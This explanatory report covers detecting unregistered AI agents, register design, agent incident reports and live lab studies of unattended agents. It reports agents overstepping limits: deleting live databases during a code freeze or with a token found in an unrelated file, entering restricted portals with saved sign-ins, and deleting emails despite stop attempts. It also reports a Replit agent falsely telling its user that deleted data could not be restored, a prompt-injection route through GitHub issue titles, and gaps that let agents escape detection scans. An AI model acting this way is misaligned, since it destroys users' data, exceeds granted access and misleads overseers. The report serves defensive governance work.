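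In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) identify four limits of network logs. The logs show a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look alike if they call the same provider. Laptops spend much of their time outside the company's network. A model that runs on the user's computer produces no external traffic. Newer encryption can hide the name of the server. An agent can also reach its model through a relay, a server with an unrelated name that passes requests on to the provider. Agents that run in a vendor's cloud may not use the company's network at all.

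Encryption leaves the size and timing of messages visible, and these can be distinctive. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could train a classifier to recognise which agent someone is using. Canale and Soulis cite a score of 0.866 out of 1 for one such classifier, on a measure that penalises both missed agents and false alarms. They point out that a company would have to train a classifier for each agent and provider, and would get only a probability, without identifying the program or user involved. The technique can also reveal private information about the company's staff.

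The provider's own usage records are often more useful, because they can show which of the company's keys was used for each call. A team can trace each call to an agent if every agent has its own key, but if ten programs share one key, the team learns only that at least one of them is active.

Invoices are a less detailed version of the same records. A charge that continues at the same rate over a holiday weekend is worth investigating, and a search of expense claims may find subscriptions that employees bought themselves. A daily job that costs a few cents is easy to miss in the total. Flat-rate subscriptions don't show individual runs, software with a built-in agent may not itemise model use, and a local model generates no bill from a provider. An invoice can also arrive weeks after the agent started.

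### Software on staff computers

Security software on staff computers can link an agent to a particular machine and user. Microsoft says its Defender software recognises more than 20 named agents on Windows and macOS. Defender lists each combination of user, device and type of agent once. In Microsoft's example, someone who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer has a single entry, which could cover 15 different jobs.

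Home-made scripts are harder to recognise because they have no product name or installer. Canale and Soulis built a free Windows tool, Agent Detector, partly to find them. It looks for home-made agents mainly by checking for programs that are connected to a known AI service and have also opened a command line. It also checks settings, installed software and records of recently used programs.

Agent Detector was tested on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands, so they left the traces of an agent without doing any work. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents that contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all three copies and a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless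 workloads. With an ordinary user's permissions, it found all 12 agents in at least three of five runs.

Canale and Soulis warn that these results overstate how well their tool works. They had changed two of its rules after seeing how earlier versions did in the same test. They also scanned within seconds of each agent starting, whereas in normal use the tool scans once an hour.

Detection depended heavily on timing. In a separate test, an agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The tool detected it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. The tool missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. It also missed one running inside a Linux system on the same Windows laptop, and one that used a relay that wasn't on the tool's list of AI services. For some providers, the tool could identify a long-lasting connection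 for no more than five minutes, because it relied on temporary Windows records that link an address to a provider's name.

These numbers can be used to estimate how hard a heartbeat agent would be to find. Suppose it works for two minutes in every 30 and is as visible during that time as the agent in the 40-scan test. A scan at a random moment would have a 2.5% chance of catching it (1/15 × 15/40). With 24 random scans a day, the chance is about 45% after one day and 99% after a week. But if the scans run exactly once an hour, each one falls at the same point in the agent's half-hour cycle. If the agent is idle at that point, the scans could miss it for months, so a team should vary its scan times.

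Lists of known products also need constant upkeep. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis designed their list. They also got a false finding because a folder they had used as evidence of one GitHub tool now belonged to a second tool as well.

### Where the sources disagree

Commercial discovery products usually combine several of these sources, which leaves the team with several lists that don't match. Okta's *AI agent discovery*, for example, describes a link to endpoint security software to find agents on staff computers, links to agent-building platforms, and a browser plug-in to find unapproved AI.

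Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that comparing the agents found in code with the programs found running is useful because it reveals mismatches. In their view, an agent that exists in code but has never run is not a governance problem, whereas a running program whose credential appears in no code is a much bigger concern. Merging the results into one list would hide this difference.

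They propose a second method for finding out what agents are trying to do. Every action goes through a checkpoint that refuses anything the organisation has not defined. The system keeps a table of refused actions, recording the name of each action and its fields but not the fields' values. If an agent tries to refund an order, an administrator might see `refund_order` and the field names `amount` and `card_number`. The table has no column for values because nobody has yet decided which are safe to keep. It has only one row for each type of action, since an agent could retry a refused action thousands of times and fill the table. The administrator can then define the action and set rules for it. This method can't find an agent that bypasses the checkpoint.

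Oswal and Cadeddu work for a vendor, Aurite AI, and report no measured outcomes. Their system runs in a small number of private pilots. It records refused actions there, but the scanning part exists only as a tested library that the running system doesn't use. The case for comparing sources therefore depends on its logic, which a small example can test.

In this invented company, the register lists 20 agents, 30 scheduled jobs call a model, and usage records show 40 identities calling one. Assume that each agent has one job at most and an identity of its own. Matching the lists gives 45 separate entries in four groups:

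| Where it appears | Number | What it probably is | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lists | 15 | A known agent at work | Compare its entry with its actual schedule and access |
| Register only | 5 | A retired agent, or one that did not run while the company was collecting records | Ask its owner; if it has retired, remove its access before its entry |
| Jobs and usage records | 15 | An unregistered agent, or a plain script that calls a model | Read the code; if it is an agent, find an owner and register it |
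| Usage records only | 10 | An agent that an event starts, a job on a schedule elsewhere, or a person using a model | Trace the identity to a person or program; suspend it if nobody can explain it |

The company should probably investigate the ten identities that appear only in usage records before the 15 unregistered jobs. It can pause any of the jobs from its scheduler while it investigates, but it doesn't yet know what starts the ten identities or where they run. Before suspending an identity, it should check what depends on it, since it may be used for something essential, such as sending the payroll.

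The five agents that appear only in the register are easy to mistake for inactive ones. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts, for example, would leave no trace in a month of usage records. If the company deletes its register entry but leaves its access in place, the agent will show up next quarter as an unknown identity.

The raw numbers in this example are little help in judging the register's quality. The register could cover anywhere from 38% of working agents (15 of 40), if all 25 unregistered identities are agents, to 100%, if they are all plain scripts and people. The company has to investigate the 25 to find out where in that range the register falls.

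The overlaps between the lists can't reliably show how many agents all three have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations from overlaps, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up in the next. Here the register contains half of the 30 scheduled jobs. If it also contained half of all the agents, its 20 entries would imply a total of 40, which is fewer than the 45 already found. The method fails here because it assumes that appearing in one list does not affect the chance of appearing in another. All 30 scheduled jobs are in the usage records, for example, and an agent on a rented server with its own model would probably be in none of the lists.

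An empty result can also mean that a scanner has stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a checking component in their own system that checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A team can detect such a failure by running a harmless test agent and confirming that each scan finds it.

### What published scans have counted

In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 68% of organisations said they had high visibility into their AI agents. Scans could test that claim, and several vendors have published scan results.

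Snyk published two reports in 2026. *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* covers customers' code, and *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* covers programmers' computers. Netskope, a network security company, analysed customers' traffic from June 2025 to July 2026. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* gives a figure for the largest US companies. The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* reports a count by Reco, which sells agent security. Onyx Security describes one customer's first scan.

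| Source | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk, code | More than 3,000 enterprise accounts, with about 1.39 million repositories | 33% run "agentic architecture" |
| Snyk, computers | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | 50.8% have at least one MCP server; 43% run two or more AI coding tools |
| Netskope | A subset of its customers, of unstated size | 75% use Claude Code, 58% Codex and 41% Ollama |
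| Microsoft | Fortune 500 companies | More than 80% have active agents built with low-code or no-code tools |
| Reco, in The Next Web | Small and midsize companies, of unstated number | 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees |
| Onyx Security | One hospitality company | More than five times as many agents as on the company's own list |

An MCP server connects a model to tools through the Model Context Protocol, Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Ollama runs models on a user's own computer. The results show that AI coding tools and the parts for building agents are now common, at least among these vendors' customers. They are much weaker evidence about unregistered agents. A laptop can have an MCP server without running an agent unattended. Reco counts AI tools of every kind, and its chief executive's examples include browser extensions and meeting tools. Most of the percentages are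 also shares of companies, not of agents.

Snyk's "two-thirds" figure needs particular care because it rests on the assumption that security teams list only models. Snyk found about three times as many AI components as models in customers' code when it counted frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and other parts as well as the models. It then treated everything except the models as invisible to security teams. The press release reports no comparison between any team's register and the scan.

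Snyk also says the share of organisations running both agent frameworks and MCP servers has nearly doubled in six months. But its percentages imply an increase of roughly two-thirds, from about 10% of organisations (36% of 28%) to about 17% (50% of 33%). The first report covered just over 500 organisations and the second more than 3,000 accounts, so part of the change may come from the different mix of customers.

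Network traffic gives only a partial picture of agent use. Netskope's count of MCP connections covers only servers on the internet, so it misses those on a user's own machine, which a scan of the computer could find. The 41% of organisations with Ollama can run agents without calling an outside provider. Calls to a provider can also greatly outnumber agents. Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs* reports Netskope figures from 2025, when 66% of organisations had users calling OpenAI's programming interface but only 5.5% had users running on-premises agents built with popular frameworks.

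Only Onyx compares a scan with a company's own list of agents, which is the relevant comparison here. But it covers one company, which Onyx chose to write about, and as a vendor Onyx has an interest in showing large gaps between the two. Okta goes further and says that organisations find "thousands of previously unknown agents" in initial scans, but doesn't say how many organisations or how many agents they already knew about. Other companies can't use either figure to predict what they would find.

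### What a register entry needs

A useful register entry lets someone who has never seen the agent work out what it is for, whom to call about it and what to switch off. Seven fields cover most of that. The table shows them filled in for an invented agent that chases late payments, with one way each field can become wrong.

| Field | Example | How it becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named finance manager, plus an engineer for faults | The manager moves to another team |
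| Purpose | Remind customers whose invoices are 30 days late | A colleague also has it offer discounts |
| Trigger | Mondays at seven, and a button in the finance system | Someone adds an inbox as a third trigger |
| Identity | Its own service account | An engineer switches it to a personal login to fix a fault and forgets to switch it back |
| Scope | Read invoices and send email to customers | The account joins a group with wider access |
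| Budget | 50 tool calls and $2 per run | A new model costs more per call |
| Expiry date | 30 June | The date passes and nobody acts on it |

Microsoft divides ownership of an agent between two roles. A sponsor is responsible to the business for it and decides when it is no longer needed, while a technical owner deals with faults and security incidents. This makes sense because the engineer who can repair an agent may not know whether the finance department still wants it.

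Scans can keep part of a register entry up to date. Microsoft says that for each agent on a staff computer, Defender records the user, the device, any MCP servers it detects and whether the agent approves its own actions. Repeated snapshots in Microsoft's inventory also show when an agent changed. People have to supply the agent's purpose and expiry date, because a scan can't determine them.

A disabled agent still needs an entry in the register. In Microsoft's directory, it can't obtain new access tokens, but it keeps its permissions and group memberships. If someone re-enables it by mistake a year later, all of that access returns without a new approval. Microsoft says that when an agent is deleted, any user account created for it stays in the directory until an administrator removes it by hand. The account can no longer sign in, but it isn't shown as disabled or deleted, so it may look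 like a live account that the register has missed.

Sign-in logs can help to find outdated entries, but a lack of recorded sign-ins is hard to interpret. One of Microsoft's security checks searches 30 days of sign-ins for evidence that people have to log in before they use an agent. If it finds none, the owner has to inspect the agent's settings, because calls that don't go through Microsoft's login system don't appear in these logs. A team that used the same 30 days to look for abandoned agents would also flag an agent that prepares quarterly accounts if it hadn't run in that period.

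An expiry date keeps a register current only if the agent loses access on that date when nobody renews it. Permissions that administrators grant directly to an agent in Microsoft's directory have no built-in end date or scheduled review. Administrators can instead grant access through a package that expires. The agent's sponsor then receives the expiry notice and decides whether to request an extension. If the sponsor has left and nobody has taken over, the access ends, and anyone who still depends on the agent will ask about it.

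## What has gone wrong: incident and audit reports

Excess access does no harm until an agent uses it by mistake or an intruder gets hold of it. Incident reports describe cases where this has happened, while audits can find excess access that nobody has used yet. The useful details in each case are what started the agent, whose credentials it held, what those credentials could reach, what ended the episode and which limit was missing.

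### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a service where users describe software and the agent writes and runs it, deleted the live database of a web app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building. Lemkin had started the agent himself and had been working with it for nine days. It deleted the database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

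The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the data. Lemkin had built the whole app and kept its database on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive. The agent therefore worked on the same platform as the live records.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, as Vanlightly recounts on a software blog. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing, when questioned, that it had "panicked". A model can write such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

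Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from an experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt the Replit incident offline and asked agents to fix a bug in a demonstration app during a code freeze. Agents built on current models wiped the live records in about half the runs when the app's tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, so they can't establish what the agent did that day, but their results make the tests' use of the live database a plausible cause. They advise keeping live credentials out of an agent's reach.

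A similar deletion in April 2026 took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

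PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He says PocketOS created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know it could delete anything. He blames Railway for not warning the company when it created the token and for not asking for confirmation before the deletion. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming his supplier, but even by his account, PocketOS had stored the token without knowing its scope, in a place where the agent could read it.

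A stop switch is little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it matters more when damage builds up item by item, as it did for Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails despite repeated attempts to stop it remotely, and that she had to intervene physically. That would not be possible with an agent on a rented server. The OECD summary is AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution.

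### An agent that any stranger could start

Cline makes a coding agent and publishes its code on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 the company set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post there. Each new issue started a run. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent could run almost any shell command on its machine. A stranger could therefore put instructions in an issue's title, and the agent might carry them out.

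The agent could read Cline's code and write to issues, but could not change the code. It shared temporary storage with another automated job, which held the credentials to publish new versions of Cline's software and did so every night. Someone who controlled the agent's job could use that storage to take control of the publishing job. A register entry that listed only the agent's GitHub permissions would not have shown this route.

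The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan went public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Strangers had been able to use it for 50 days by then. Cline also began replacing the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had finished.

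Eight days later, someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed OpenClaw on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. Cline replaced the version and revoked the token after about eight hours. The company calls the effect on users low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release contained no other change. But some people's computers now had an agent program that nobody had chosen to install, and anyone scanning them for unregistered agents would have had to explain it.

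Cline's account is unusually useful because the company admits to ignoring a warning and deleting the wrong token. Cline does not say who obtained the npm token or when, so the link between the agent and the altered release is very likely but not documented step by step. The company has since dropped AI sorting and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens and now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

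### Stolen tokens and a hijacked tool

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to their other systems to keep track of conversations with customers. In August 2025 intruders took data from many of these companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. They used stolen OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to the accounts, so they didn't need the agent to do anything.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders exported records of accounts, users, support cases and sales opportunities, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Tokens for a related product also gave them access to email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's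 Salesforce tokens. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen, a Google analyst, as saying that over 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", though the number that lost data may be lower.

Each customer had approved Drift's access, but Salesloft held the tokens. According to The Record, investigators found that the intruder had access to one of Salesloft's GitHub accounts from March to June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud storage. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved app, when they had extended their security boundary into Salesloft's cloud. A customer could have had a complete register of its agents and still lost the data. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, as would tokens that worked only from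 Drift's own servers.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was far larger, at about $6.3 billion, but an AI tool played a smaller part in it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on 3 November. The attackers first gained control of one engineer's work computer. On 20 October they used it to reach an internal AI tool, through which they compromised two more engineers' computers. One of those computers held a token with permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and Binance's wallets then sent them the money within four minutes.

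Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission. Segal said of these, "None of it required a model." That fits Binance's account, since a token with that permission would have been just as dangerous in an ordinary theft.

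It is harder to say how much the AI tool mattered. Better limits on it might have prevented the theft if it was the attackers' only route to the other two computers, but it only saved them time if they had another easy route. Binance's account, as Muncaster relays it, doesn't settle this. It also doesn't explain whether the tool chose its own actions, whose credentials it used or what it was for, so the tool may not have been an autonomous agent. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the company found the old controls inadequate.

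### Excess access that nobody had used

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US finance companies call these checks "Know Your Customer". One agent co-ordinates several others, which verify documents, fetch credit records and look up the company's current policy. About four in five cases finish the same day without a human reviewer. The previous process, a mix of manual work and fixed rules, typically took two to three days.

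The agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed. The company's access system assigned permissions by job role and could not tie a credential to a single agent's task, so broad accounts became the default. An access review then found permissions that no role could justify. The reviewers objected that an agent could do more than an individual case required. In regulated finance that is a failure even though nobody had abused the permissions, because the company has to show that its agents could not have exceeded their mandate.

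The accounts were broad mainly because the company's access system was designed for employees, rather than because it was hard to predict what an agent would do. The co-ordinating agent takes the others through a fixed sequence, which makes that part of the system closer to a workflow, so someone could have listed most of the necessary permissions in advance.

Guda and colleagues report two other failures. First, nobody could match the logs of the agents' tool calls to applicants. The team fixed this by adding a case number to every call, which meant altering each tool. Second, the agents kept using an outdated policy and asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. This happened because, as a safeguard, a person had to approve each new policy before the agents could use it, and the old one stayed in force until then.

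Reviewers can find excess access like this before it causes an incident. These service accounts had caused none, so an incident report would never have mentioned them. But this is one system, described by people who built it, and one example can't show how many other companies have the same problem.

### Failures that a plain script could also cause

Comparing an agent with a fixed script that has the same credentials helps separate the risks of agents from those of careless access. A script with Drift's tokens would have exposed the same customer records. The credit company's accounts and Binance's deployment token would have given any program too much access.

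The database deletions were only partly specific to AI agents. If Replit's tests used the live database, an ordinary test script could have wiped it too. At PocketOS, an ordinary script would probably have stopped at the failed login, but the model looked for another key. That key's excessive scope then let it delete the database.

Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour when they recreated a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. Their agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, but in none of the 30 control runs. An agent may use any credential its user has left accessible, so its real scope includes everything those credentials open.

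In August 2026 an AI assistant caused a smaller harm in Australia that also depended on a model's choice. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cites an ABC News report that the assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. A booking script would have removed the customer only if somebody had written that step into it. The gym's software was also at fault, because it should have refused the changes.

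*Agent Authenticator* (2026) identifies four kinds of credential failure in five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. Two of these also affect ordinary scripts: credentials that any nearby program can read and use, and permissions that are too broad or last too long. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, which are easily stolen, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

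Agents make the other two failures worse. The first is that a safeguard runs inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also defeat the safeguard. Lemkin's code freeze was a simple example, since it relied on the agent to obey, though no attacker was involved. The second is that outside services cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's.

Cline's agent started with nobody present, and strangers decided both what it read and when. If an employee had looked at each issue before starting the agent, they might have spotted a suspicious title. The agent might act on anything it read. A careless script can also let an issue's title run commands, but the fault is then in a particular line of code, which a reviewer can find.

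Most of the other well-known failures provide only limited evidence about unattended agents. Lemkin was working with his agent when it deleted the data, and the PocketOS agent was doing a routine programming task. None of the cases here clearly involves an agent started on a schedule. They are good evidence for limiting access, but an organisation worried about heartbeats or endless repetition will learn more from laboratory studies of agents left running.

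### What case reports leave out

Two collections of incidents appear to differ on whether attackers or ordinary mistakes cause most of the harm. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 (86%) of 72 incidents with real-world harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 184 records with real harm, of which 87 (47%) were safety failures without an attacker.

Much of the gap probably comes from the collections' different inclusion rules. Wang and colleagues include an incident only if an agent took a harmful action through a tool. The registry also covers attacks on AI systems and harm that people caused by acting on a model's output. The Drift thefts seem not to meet Wang and colleagues' rule, because the intruders used the tokens themselves rather than acting through an agent. A manager who read only the 86% figure could conclude that stolen credentials are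 a minor problem, even though the collection's rules excluded many such cases.

Neither collection can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how often they worked properly. The registry has 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and caused real harm, but those could come from a million runs or ten billion. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a related gap in reports of agents that exceeded their permitted scope. These reports don't give the number of earlier attempts or the number that controls blocked, so they contain little evidence of controls that worked.

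The same problem makes it hard to judge whether human approval helps. In the registry, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for agents that need approval. But nearly all the records on agents that need approval come from researchers who demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, usually without harming anyone. Only two describe a real attack or a safety failure. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the difference to autonomy.

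Many failures also stay private. Cline's weakness might have stayed private for longer if Khan had not published it. Segal notes that employees who fall for a fake job interview have a personal reason not to report it, since they would have to admit they were looking for another job. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, especially if no customer has noticed. As a result, public collections of incidents probably over-represent dramatic deletions by well-known products, and they include almost no cases of excess permissions that nobody has used.

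The people who do report often have something to defend or sell. A customer may blame a supplier, a supplier may stress how quickly it recovered, and Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls. Even simple facts can be wrong. The AI Incident Database's report of the PocketOS deletion gives the date as Friday 25 April 2026, but that day was a Saturday. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong. In two cases the sources contradicted the story altogether. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

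Such errors matter less to a company checking its own systems than to anyone counting incidents, because the company can look for each missing limit in the table without knowing how common that failure is elsewhere.

| Case | What started the agent | Whose credentials | What ended it | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A user's request | Access to the user's project, including live data | The user restored the data | A separate database for development |
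| Drift, August 2025 | Nothing; intruders used its tokens directly | Customers' tokens, held by the vendor | The vendor and Salesforce revoked the tokens | Narrow tokens that work only from the vendor's servers |
| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026 | Any new GitHub issue | The agent's own; later a stolen publishing token | Cline removed the agent, then revoked the token eight days later | No shell access, and no storage shared with the publishing job |
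| Binance, October 2026 | Attackers, through an engineer's computer | Unknown for the AI tool; an engineer's token for the theft | The theft was complete within four minutes | A narrower deployment permission |
| Credit company, 2026 paper | An application for credit | Broad service accounts | An access review found the excess | Permissions tied to each agent's task |

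## What agents do when left running: live laboratory studies

Researchers can study unattended agents directly by giving them real tools, leaving them switched on and recording what happens. The best-known study of this kind, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), set up six agents and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks in February.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

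The agents ran on OpenClaw. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) that stayed on around the clock. The agents could run any shell command, use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were new at the time, but stronger ones have since come out.

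Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Other researchers could write to the agent but had no authority over it. A later version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that this arrangement went against OpenClaw's security recommendation not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly. The results therefore apply better to an agent that strangers can reach, such as Cline's issue sorter, than to an assistant that only its owner can contact.

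The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. One agent, Ash, gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Ash also wiped its own mail software to protect an outsider's secret, but the email containing the secret remained on the mail provider's server. In other tests the agents acted safely, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails.

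An agent that starts when a message arrives needs a stop switch, because it may keep replying after it has promised to stop. In one of the failures, a researcher who complained about privacy pressured Ash into agreeing to leave the chat server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it, because each message started another run and Ash had no way to block messages.

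### Four attempts to start an endless loop

The researchers also tried to get agents stuck in a loop. Someone who did not own the agents made four attempts over Discord.

In the first, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file and checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes. It then declared the files stable, and the job ended cleanly.

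The second request was designed to trap Ash in a job that could never finish. Ash was to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor the same file to see whether it had gone out of date, so each check would change the file. Ash wrote two small scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

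For the third attempt, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of another copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so the two could compare. Ash identified the mistake but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion itself and ended the conversation.

In the last attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question, so that the exchange would continue. The agents used the conversation to design a set of rules for working together. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

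The two versions of the study differ on how long this exchange lasted. In the February preprint, Shapira and colleagues put it at nine days or more and about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text providers count to measure a model's use), and said the owner eventually intervened. According to the later version, which links its claims to the chat logs and no longer gives a token figure, the exchange lasted about one hour on 8 February and the agents cancelled their own relay jobs. The team has been collecting corrections from a check of the paper against its logs, according to Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*. This probably explains the change.

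Because of those logs, the figure of an hour is more credible than nine days. The correction also changes who ended the exchange, so anyone who cites the study as evidence that two agents talked for over a week until a person stopped them is probably repeating an error.

### What a short request can leave behind

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 60,000 tokens originally reported for the relay would have cost 30 cents. The processes the agents left behind are a bigger problem, and the correction does not affect the account of Ash's two scripts.

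When asked to watch a file, Ash left two programs running on the owner's server with no end date, although the person asking had no authority over the server. Someone making such a request may expect the work to end with the conversation. Limiting Ash's steps per run or cancelling its schedule would not have stopped the programs, because they ran outside the agent's loop. If the scripts made no calls to a model, as seems likely for simple file checks, they would also be missing from the provider's usage records and invoices. To find them, someone would have to look at the processes running on the machine, then work out what had started them and whether anything depended on them. Restarting the machine would probably end such scripts, but a scheduled job like Flux's can survive a restart.

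Storage use can grow in a similar way. A researcher asked the two Claude-based agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working normally. The agents had not told their owner about the growing storage use. Limits on tokens and spending would not cover this, so an organisation also needs limits on storage and background processes.

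An ordinary instruction can also cause repetition. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when a message needed no further reply. The owner first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. It took several days to get the instruction right. This case is probably closer to everyday office use than the relay, since it involved no attacker and a task many people would give an agent.

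### How little the agents did unprompted

People started most of the agents' actions. The agents could have used heartbeats and scheduled jobs to keep working through a long task, but they rarely did unless an owner told them to. One agent, Ash, tended to ask for detailed guidance even when it had instructions to act autonomously.

Technical faults explain some of this. Before an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February, scheduled jobs often failed to run, so a person frequently had to restart a job or tell an agent to check its email. But the researchers did not see agents organise their own work this way after the upgrade either.

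A false alarm led to the looping tests. Two agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. A record of what triggered each run would have let the owner see this before the shutdown.

Later software has also had scheduling faults. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which reports tests of coding agents from October, describes a scheduled task that stayed in place but did not run when the software operated without its interactive interface. The functions for listing and stopping tasks were also unreliable. This could be worse than a scheduler that fails completely, because an owner might assume a task has ended when it could still run under other conditions.

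The looping tests can't show how often agents leave processes behind. Two of the four attempts did so, but the researchers designed the attempts to cause loops, so they aren't a random sample of similar requests. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7% to 93%. The team also did not document every unsuccessful attempt to make the agents fail. Shapira and colleagues don't claim to estimate failure rates. They argue, reasonably, that a single clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists. An organisation that gives agents shell access should plan for leftover processes.

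### Agents that choose their own work

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite, since its agents readily found things to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its own last note and told it that it could do what it wanted. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run.

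In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. One designed a search algorithm modelled on ants, wrote code for it and checked the code for errors without being able to run it. In four runs the agents devised experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they wrote philosophically about their own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

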